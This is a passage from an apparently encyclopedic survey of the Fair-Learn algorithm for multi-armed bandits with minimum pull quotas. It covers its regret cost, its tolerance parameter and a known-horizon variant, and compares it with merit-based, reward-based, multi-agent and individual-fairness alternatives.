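The quotas probably add more regret than the 13,200 difference between 34,500 and 21,300, because both figures are upper limits and UCB1's is loose. In practice, UCB1 keeps the indices of all the arms roughly level, so a weaker arm's bonus exceeds the best arm's by about the gap between their mean rewards. Solving for the pulls on that basis gives UCB1 roughly 42,000 pulls of arm 2 and a total regret of around 4,000. If that is right, all nine quotas require more pulls than UCB1 would have made anyway, and Fair-UCB's regret is close to 27,000,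 of which the quotas account for some 23,000.

### What a larger tolerance buys

The tolerance α is the user's means of trading fairness for reward. Each extra pull of tolerance spares Fair-Learn one forced pull of every weaker arm whose quota exceeds its exploration need. In the main example, a tolerance of ten pulls saves about five units of reward out of 27,000. Savings on a useful scale require tolerances that take away much of the quota:

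| Tolerance α | Pulls guaranteed to each arm by round 1,000,000 | Bound on ordinary regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | 34,500 |
| 10,000 | 40,000 | 30,200 |
| 20,000 | 30,000 | 26,200 |
| 30,000 | 20,000 | 23,000 |
| 40,000 | 10,000 | 21,300 |

Arms move from the linear to the logarithmic group at different tolerances. Arm 5 moves at about 5,800. Arm 10 moves last, at about 38,900, and by then its guarantee has shrunk from 5 percent of the rounds to 1.1 percent.

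Even this holds only for a horizon of a million rounds. With the same tolerance and ten million rounds, the quota requires about 461,000 pulls of arm 10, while exploration requires about 12,900, so the regret from that arm is linear again. For any fixed α and any positive quota on a weaker arm, regret eventually grows linearly. A tolerance that grew fast enough to prevent this would effectively remove the quota.

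Patil and colleagues simulated the trade-off on the same instance. As α rose, regret fell and the largest deficit grew. Above a threshold value of α, regret dropped sharply to the logarithmic level of UCB1. They note that the threshold depends on the instance. A user cannot calculate it in advance because it depends on the unknown gaps. The journal version added a second instance, again with ten arms and quotas of 0.05 but with mean rewards spread from 0.8 down to 0.1, over 100,000 rounds. Regret again fell as α rose. The quotas reduce reward much more in this instance because the gaps are wider. With α = 0, the loss was 17,500 out of a possible 80,000, or 22 percent, compared with 3.4 percent in the main instance.

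Fang and colleagues tested Fair-Learn with eight arms over 10,000 rounds, varying the tolerance α from zero up to an arm's whole quota. As soon as they raised α above zero, all the arms under Fair-Learn fell below their quotas together. Under their own penalty method, the arms fell below their quotas one by one, and the arms nearly as good as the best one kept theirs longest. On film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, with 13, 31 or 118 films as arms, the penalty method also earned more reward than Fair-Learn at the same level of unfairness.

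Their measure of unfairness, however, is the total shortfall at the end of the run, so it does not reflect that Fair-Learn also meets the quotas in earlier rounds. The penalty method also saves reward by placing most of the shortfall on the worst arms, which are often the arms the quotas were meant to protect.

### A different learner inside Fair-Learn

Patil and colleagues prove r-Regret bounds only for Fair-UCB, but they also tested a version with Thompson sampling. This method keeps a probability distribution for each arm's mean reward, draws one value from each and pulls the arm with the highest draw. Over 80,000 rounds of the main instance, it settled on the best arm faster than UCB1, as it usually does without quotas. They describe the r-Regret of the two versions as comparable in order of growth.

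The choice of learner matters most in a run of 80,000 rounds, because the quotas give each arm only 4,000 pulls in that time, which is too few to tell apart arms whose mean rewards differ by 0.02. Once the quotas provide enough pulls to do so, a better learner can reduce the lost reward only slightly.

All the instances in the paper are synthetic. Patil and colleagues say they made the gaps in the main instance small so that the algorithm would need longer to find the best arm, and because this made the differences between algorithms clearer. They also ran other quotas and kept the ones "suitable for the purpose of representation". Such simulations can confirm that the algorithm behaves as the theorems predict and show effects that the theorems don't settle, such as the speed of Thompson sampling. But they are weak evidence of how much reward a quota would lose on a real platform, because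 the loss depends on the gaps, which Patil and colleagues chose themselves. The MovieLens test uses real ratings but draws them from fixed distributions, whereas the appeal of an advertisement can change from week to week.

### If the horizon is known

Patil and colleagues offer a variant, T-Fair-UCB, for users who know T in advance and need the quotas to hold only at the end. It first pulls each arm r_i·T times, or once if r_i·T is less than 1, and then runs UCB1 for the remaining rounds. The early pulls add no r-Regret, because the quotas require them anyway, and UCB1 starts with the information they provide.

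Patil and colleagues say that such an algorithm can trade off fairness and regret more effectively, but they prove the same bound for it as for Fair-UCB with α = 0. The user also gives up the guarantee that quotas are met at every round. In the main example, the quota phase takes the first 500,000 rounds. If the algorithm works through the arms one after another, it first pulls arm 10 in round 450,001, although that arm's quota requires a pull by round 20.

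The breach comes from the order of the pulls, which the algorithm does not specify. If it took the ten arms in turn, each would get one pull in every ten rounds, twice its quota, and no arm would fall below its quota at any point. With unequal quotas, Tijdeman's rule could set the order. An arm might still get no pulls in the second half of the run, and a process that stopped after 500,000 rounds would already have lost the full 27,000 in reward, when the quotas should have accounted for only 13,500 by then.

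## Choosing between this guarantee and the alternatives

Fair-Learn decides every pull, so it can keep an arm at its quota in every round and every run. This guarantee suits a user who wants to protect the number of pulls. Other researchers protect an expected share, a share that depends on merit, a minimum reward, or the people the choices affect, and most of these goals cannot be guaranteed as strictly.

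### A share of the pulls by other means

An algorithm can guarantee each arm a minimum probability of being pulled instead of a minimum number of pulls. Such guarantees hold only in expectation, not in every run. Patil and colleagues compare their rule, Fair-Learn, with a method for personalised news feeds by L. Elisa Celis and colleagues, which draws items at random and gives each at least a set chance. They add that Celis's method has to solve at least one optimization problem per round, while Fair-Learn only compares deficits. According to *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a 2020 method by Chen and colleagues sets a similar minimum on each arm's overall probability when the algorithm also has information about each user.

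Celis's floor is a minimum probability that applies to each user separately, so everyone has at least that chance of seeing each item. A quota counts displays over all users, so Fair-Learn could meet a housing advertisement's quota by showing it only to men. Patil and colleagues write that their model "can directly be adapted" to the news-feed setting. One way would be to run a separate copy of Fair-Learn for each type of user, which is practical only if there are few types.

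A fixed schedule can meet quotas as strictly as Fair-Learn does. In *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates*, Claure, Chen and colleagues (2020) give all arms the same quota v and divide the rounds into blocks of length 1/v. Each arm has one reserved round in every block, and a version of UCB chooses the arm in the free rounds. For example, with two arms and a quota of 25 percent, arm 1 gets the first round of every four, arm 2 gets the third, and the algorithm chooses in the second and fourth. After t rounds, every arm has been pulled at least v·t times, rounded down, which meets the quota with α = 0.

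Like Tijdeman's rule, the timetable prevents long gaps between pulls, but exploratory pulls no longer count towards later quotas. Claure and colleagues measure regret only in the free rounds, and their bound for each weaker arm is, apart from smaller terms,

(16 ln T / Δ_i) · (1 − kv) / (1 − (k − 1)v)

The second factor is the fraction of exploration that happens in free rounds. In the two-arm example, an arm can get at most three of every four rounds, and two of those three are free, so the factor is two thirds. With a gap of 0.2 and a million rounds, the bound is about 740 clicks, while the quota reduces the total by 50,000. For a user with equal quotas who knows the horizon, 740 clicks is a small loss to accept in return for even spacing.

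### Quotas among human teammates

Claure and colleagues also tested how people react to quotas. They recruited 290 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept the data of 282. Pairs of strangers played a shared game of Tetris. On each of the game's 30 turns, the algorithm decided who would control the next seven pieces. Each pair played under one guaranteed share per player, either 25, 33 or 50 percent. Afterwards the players rated on seven-point scales how much they trusted the system and how fair the division of pieces was.

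The researchers expected smaller quotas to reduce trust and perceived fairness among the weaker players (the lower scorer in each pair). Trust differed between the three groups. Weaker players trusted the system more with a quota of 33 percent than with 25 percent (p = 0.037), but the difference between 50 and 25 percent was not quite significant (p = 0.061). The paper reports p = 0.025 for the overall test, but its test statistic, F(2, 138) = 3.172, corresponds to about 0.045, so the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests.

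Perceived fairness did not differ significantly between the quotas. But within the 25 percent group, weaker players rated the division less fair to themselves than stronger players did (3.97 against 4.82). Some participants accepted an unequal division because the team's score was the goal. One wrote that the other player was much better and "deserved to play more pieces".

Claure and colleagues had also expected larger quotas to lower the team's score by giving the weaker player more turns. They found no significant difference, and the median score was higher with larger quotas. Weaker players tended to score less per turn when they had fewer turns, perhaps because they made less effort. If so, quotas for human arms may reduce total reward by less than the regret bounds suggest, because those bounds assume that an arm's mean reward stays the same however often the algorithm pulls it. *Mitigating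 Disparity while Maximizing Reward* (2022) drops this assumption and studies arms whose rewards rise, at a diminishing rate, as they receive more pulls.

Claure and colleagues compared larger quotas with smaller ones but left out a group without quotas, because in pilot games it divided the pieces much as the 25 percent group did. They also identified the weaker player only after the game, so a few bad early turns could both reduce a player's later turns and cause that player to be classed as the weaker one. Still, the study offers some evidence on how large a quota should be, which Patil and colleagues leave to the user. A quota of a third of the turns was enough to raise trust, and an equal split brought no clear further gain.

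### A share that depends on merit

Some users will object to any rule that picks an arm known to be worse. The definition by Matthew Joseph and colleagues, in *Fairness in Learning* (2016), forbids an algorithm from choosing a worse arm with higher probability than a better one, except with a small chance of error, so the algorithm must treat two arms equally until it can tell them apart. The paper proves that in some cases every algorithm that is fair in this sense keeps losing a constant amount of reward per round for a number of rounds that grows at least as fast as k³, where k is the number of arms. Doubling the number of arms can therefore make this period eight times as long. The loss then ends, whereas a quota reduces reward for as long as the process runs.

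Fair-Learn breaks the rule against favouring a worse arm over a better one whenever it forces a pull of a weaker arm, because it chooses that arm with certainty in that round. Probability floors conflict with the rule less, because an algorithm that has identified the best arm can give every other arm the same small chance of being pulled in each round without breaking the rule.

Joseph's definition still allows the best arm to end up with every pull. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness of Exposure in Stochastic Bandits*, object to this "winner-takes-all" outcome. They give the example of a website that promotes new music albums. A standard algorithm soon finds the album with the most clicks and keeps showing it, even if others are almost as good, and this may drive deserving artists out of business. They propose that each arm's probability should be proportional to its merit:

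π(i) = f(μ_i) / Σ f(μ_j)

where the user chooses the merit function f and the sum runs over all arms. Their algorithms learn these shares, and both the lost reward and the total distance from the fair shares grow roughly as √(k·T). The merit function must stay above some positive minimum and must not change abruptly with the mean reward. Without either condition, there are cases in which every algorithm's distance from the fair shares grows in proportion to T.

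Wang and colleagues criticise methods that guarantee minimum exposure, including Fair-Learn, for ignoring merit. In the ten-arm example from the simulations, the second-best arm's mean reward is only 0.02 below the best arm's. Yet a policy that knows the means and keeps the quotas gives the second-best arm 5 percent of the pulls, the same as the worst arm, and the best arm 55 percent, because the best arm gets every pull the quotas leave over. If pulls were allocated in proportion to merit, with merit equal to mean reward, the two best arms would get 10.7 and 10.5 percent. That allocation would lose about 52,800 in reward over a million rounds, compared with 27,000 under the quotas.

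There are also good reasons to ignore merit. An arm's owner knows a quota in advance and can check it against a log. A merit-based share depends on mean rewards, which nobody knows at the start and an auditor would have to estimate. Merit also means whatever the reward measures, so in the housing example a share based on revenue would still favour men. Merit is irrelevant when the arms are transmitters in a wireless network.

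A merit rule also requires the user to make a value judgement, because the choice of f determines how unequal the shares are. *Simultaneously Achieving Group Exposure Fairness and Within-Group Meritocracy in Stochastic Bandits* (2024) combines the two ideas by protecting each group's exposure and applying merit within each group. This would suit a user who cares about small businesses as a class rather than about each one.

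### A minimum reward for each arm

A crowd worker may care more about earnings than about the number of tasks. Wu, Ji and Li (2025), in *On the Low-Complexity of Fair Learning for Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandit*, guarantee each arm a minimum average reward λ_i. Their method is similar in structure to LFG, except that each arm's virtual queue records a "reward debt". Each round, the debt rises by slightly more than λ_i and falls by the reward the arm brings in.

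Their main contribution is to speed up the method when it pulls several arms at once. The number of possible sets of arms can grow exponentially with the number of arms, so they compare only a few random sets with the previous round's choice. They prove that the arms' cumulative shortfall still falls to zero after a certain number of rounds.

A reward guarantee works against the merit principle because weaker arms need more pulls to meet it. An arm with mean reward μ_i needs a fraction λ_i / μ_i of the pulls to reach λ_i. The table compares the rules for the three advertisements with click rates of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, assuming the operator already knows these rates.

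| Rule | First ad | Second ad | Third ad | Clicks per million visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best advertisement only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 700,000 |
| Quotas of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.25 | 45% | 30% | 25% | 565,000 |
| Share proportional to click rate | 43.8% | 31.3% | 25% | 562,500 |
| Share proportional to the fourth power of click rate | 73.2% | 19.0% | 7.8% | 638,500 |
| At least 0.15 clicks per visit for each advertisement | 32.5% | 30% | 37.5% | 527,500 |

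Under the reward guarantee, the worst advertisement gets the most displays. Guaranteeing 0.2 clicks per visit for each advertisement would be impossible because it would take 119 percent of the displays. The operator cannot know this before learning the click rates, but anyone can check in advance that quotas add up to less than 1.

Baudry, Merlis and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-armed bandits with guaranteed revenue per arm*, handle uncertainty about the rewards with an algorithm that switches between cautious and optimistic estimates of them. They do not assume that the user knows a safe policy to start from, or that the guarantees leave any room to spare. They also find that acting on the plain estimates leads to smaller long-term shortfalls than acting cautiously, but not when shortfalls are counted round by round. Yahmed, El Ferchichi and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Armed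 Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints*, extend the idea to different types of user, where each arm has to meet its minimum revenue only in total across the types.

No method can guarantee rewards as strictly as Fair-Learn guarantees pulls, because rewards depend on chance. An advertisement with a click rate of 0.4 may get no clicks in its first ten displays, whichever algorithm is used. A user who needs a guarantee that holds in every run therefore needs one based on pulls.

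### The people whom the choices affect

In many applications the arms are policies or programmes, and fairness is owed to the people they affect. *Fair Algorithms for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits*, by Hossain, Micha and Shah, draws this contrast with the work of Patil and colleagues, calling its own arms "inanimate". In its model, each pull gives a separate reward to every person affected, or *agent*. Suppose four of ten agents benefit only from arm 1 and the other six only from arm 2. Maximizing the total reward means always pulling arm 2, so the four get nothing. Hossain and colleagues instead maximize the product of the agents' expected rewards, known as Nash social welfare. In this example, that means pulling arm 1 with probability 0.4 and arm 2 with probability 0.6.

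The user cannot set individual guarantees under that rule. In *Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits with Minimum Reward Guarantee Fairness*, Manupriya, Himanshu and colleagues (2025) guarantee each agent i a chosen fraction C_i of the maximum expected reward that agent could get under any policy. Ganesh Ghalme co-wrote both this paper and the Fair-Learn paper. The 2025 paper states that earlier work on fair bandits, including guarantees on how often each arm is pulled, does not generalize to reward guarantees for several agents.

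Yet one of Manupriya and colleagues' proofs relies on something very close to quotas. If the fractions C_i add up to at most 1, giving each agent's favourite arm a share of at least C_i always keeps the promises. A user who already knows every agent's favourite could therefore set these shares as quotas and run Fair-Learn, as long as the quotas meet its limits. Learning the favourites is harder, and having to do so weakens the guarantee. The total shortfall under their algorithm can grow as T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors, and they prove that no algorithm can do better than √T in general. Under Fair-Learn, by contrast, an arm's shortfall never exceeds α.

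Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Online Fair Division with Bandit Learning*, study a food bank that has to divide incoming food among pantries without knowing what each one needs. They require that every pantry expect at least as much value as it would get from a purely random division. This requirement and minimum pull shares can both be met, since the random division satisfies both, and Schiffer and Zhang's own algorithm starts with it. They nevertheless call the two incompatible, because some acceptable divisions never send certain foods to certain pantries. Their example does show that guaranteeing every pantry a minimum share of every food is unnecessary and could waste food on pantries that have little use for it.

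Xue and colleagues require similar individuals to have similar chances of being chosen. A lender who maximizes reward may approve one applicant and reject another with almost the same finances because they fall on opposite sides of a cutoff. Xue and colleagues limit the difference between two applicants' probabilities of approval to at most a constant L times the distance between their characteristics. If L is 2 and the applicants are 0.1 apart, their probabilities can differ by at most 20 percentage points.

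Patil and colleagues' guarantee protects arms rather than individuals, but the two kinds of protection are connected. Under certain conditions, the best policy that treats similar people similarly gives both of its arms, such as approval and rejection, a probability above some positive minimum. The converse does not hold, because a lender could meet a quota of 30 percent approvals with a sharp cutoff and still approve one of two nearly identical applicants while rejecting the other. Learning a policy that treats similar people similarly also incurs more regret when applicants have many characteristics. With four, the regret grows as T^(2/3) instead of √T, apart from logarithmic factors.

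Sarkar, Dutta and Chowdhury (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Bandits*, use "fairness" in another sense. Each round represents a different person, such as a patient in a clinical trial, and nobody should bear too much of the burden of exploration. Quotas can work against this aim, because every forced pull gives someone a treatment that earlier results may already have shown to be worse.

### Later work and reception

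Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), including Patil, extend quotas beyond bandits in *Long-Term Resource Allocation Fairness in Average Markov Decision Process (AMDP) Environment*. They study systems that move between states, where each action affects both the reward and the next state. Their quota is the minimum long-run fraction of time that the system must spend in each state. In one example, a server runs jobs for several clients and earns more from some than from others. To protect a client who pays little, the operator sets a quota for the states in which few of that client's jobs are waiting.

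Such quotas may be impossible to meet. If the system enters a state with probability 0.1 whatever the algorithm does, no policy can keep it there 20 percent of the time. Ghalme and colleagues assume that some policy meets the quotas, and suggest ensuring this by adding an action that moves the system to a random state. Their algorithm requires a simulator of the system, and it meets the quotas only approximately and in the long run. This guarantee is much closer to LFG's than to Fair-Learn's, because the algorithm can't choose the next state directly and so can't correct a shortfall at once.

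Few other researchers have built on Fair-Learn itself. Fang, Li and Samorodnitsky ran it as a competitor to their penalty method, and Xue and colleagues relate one of their results to it. Wang and colleagues criticise its approach in one sentence, and Hossain and colleagues mention it to distinguish their own goal from its goal. The *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the rule and its limit of 1/(k − 1) on quotas. Fair-Learn has no known deployment on a real platform.
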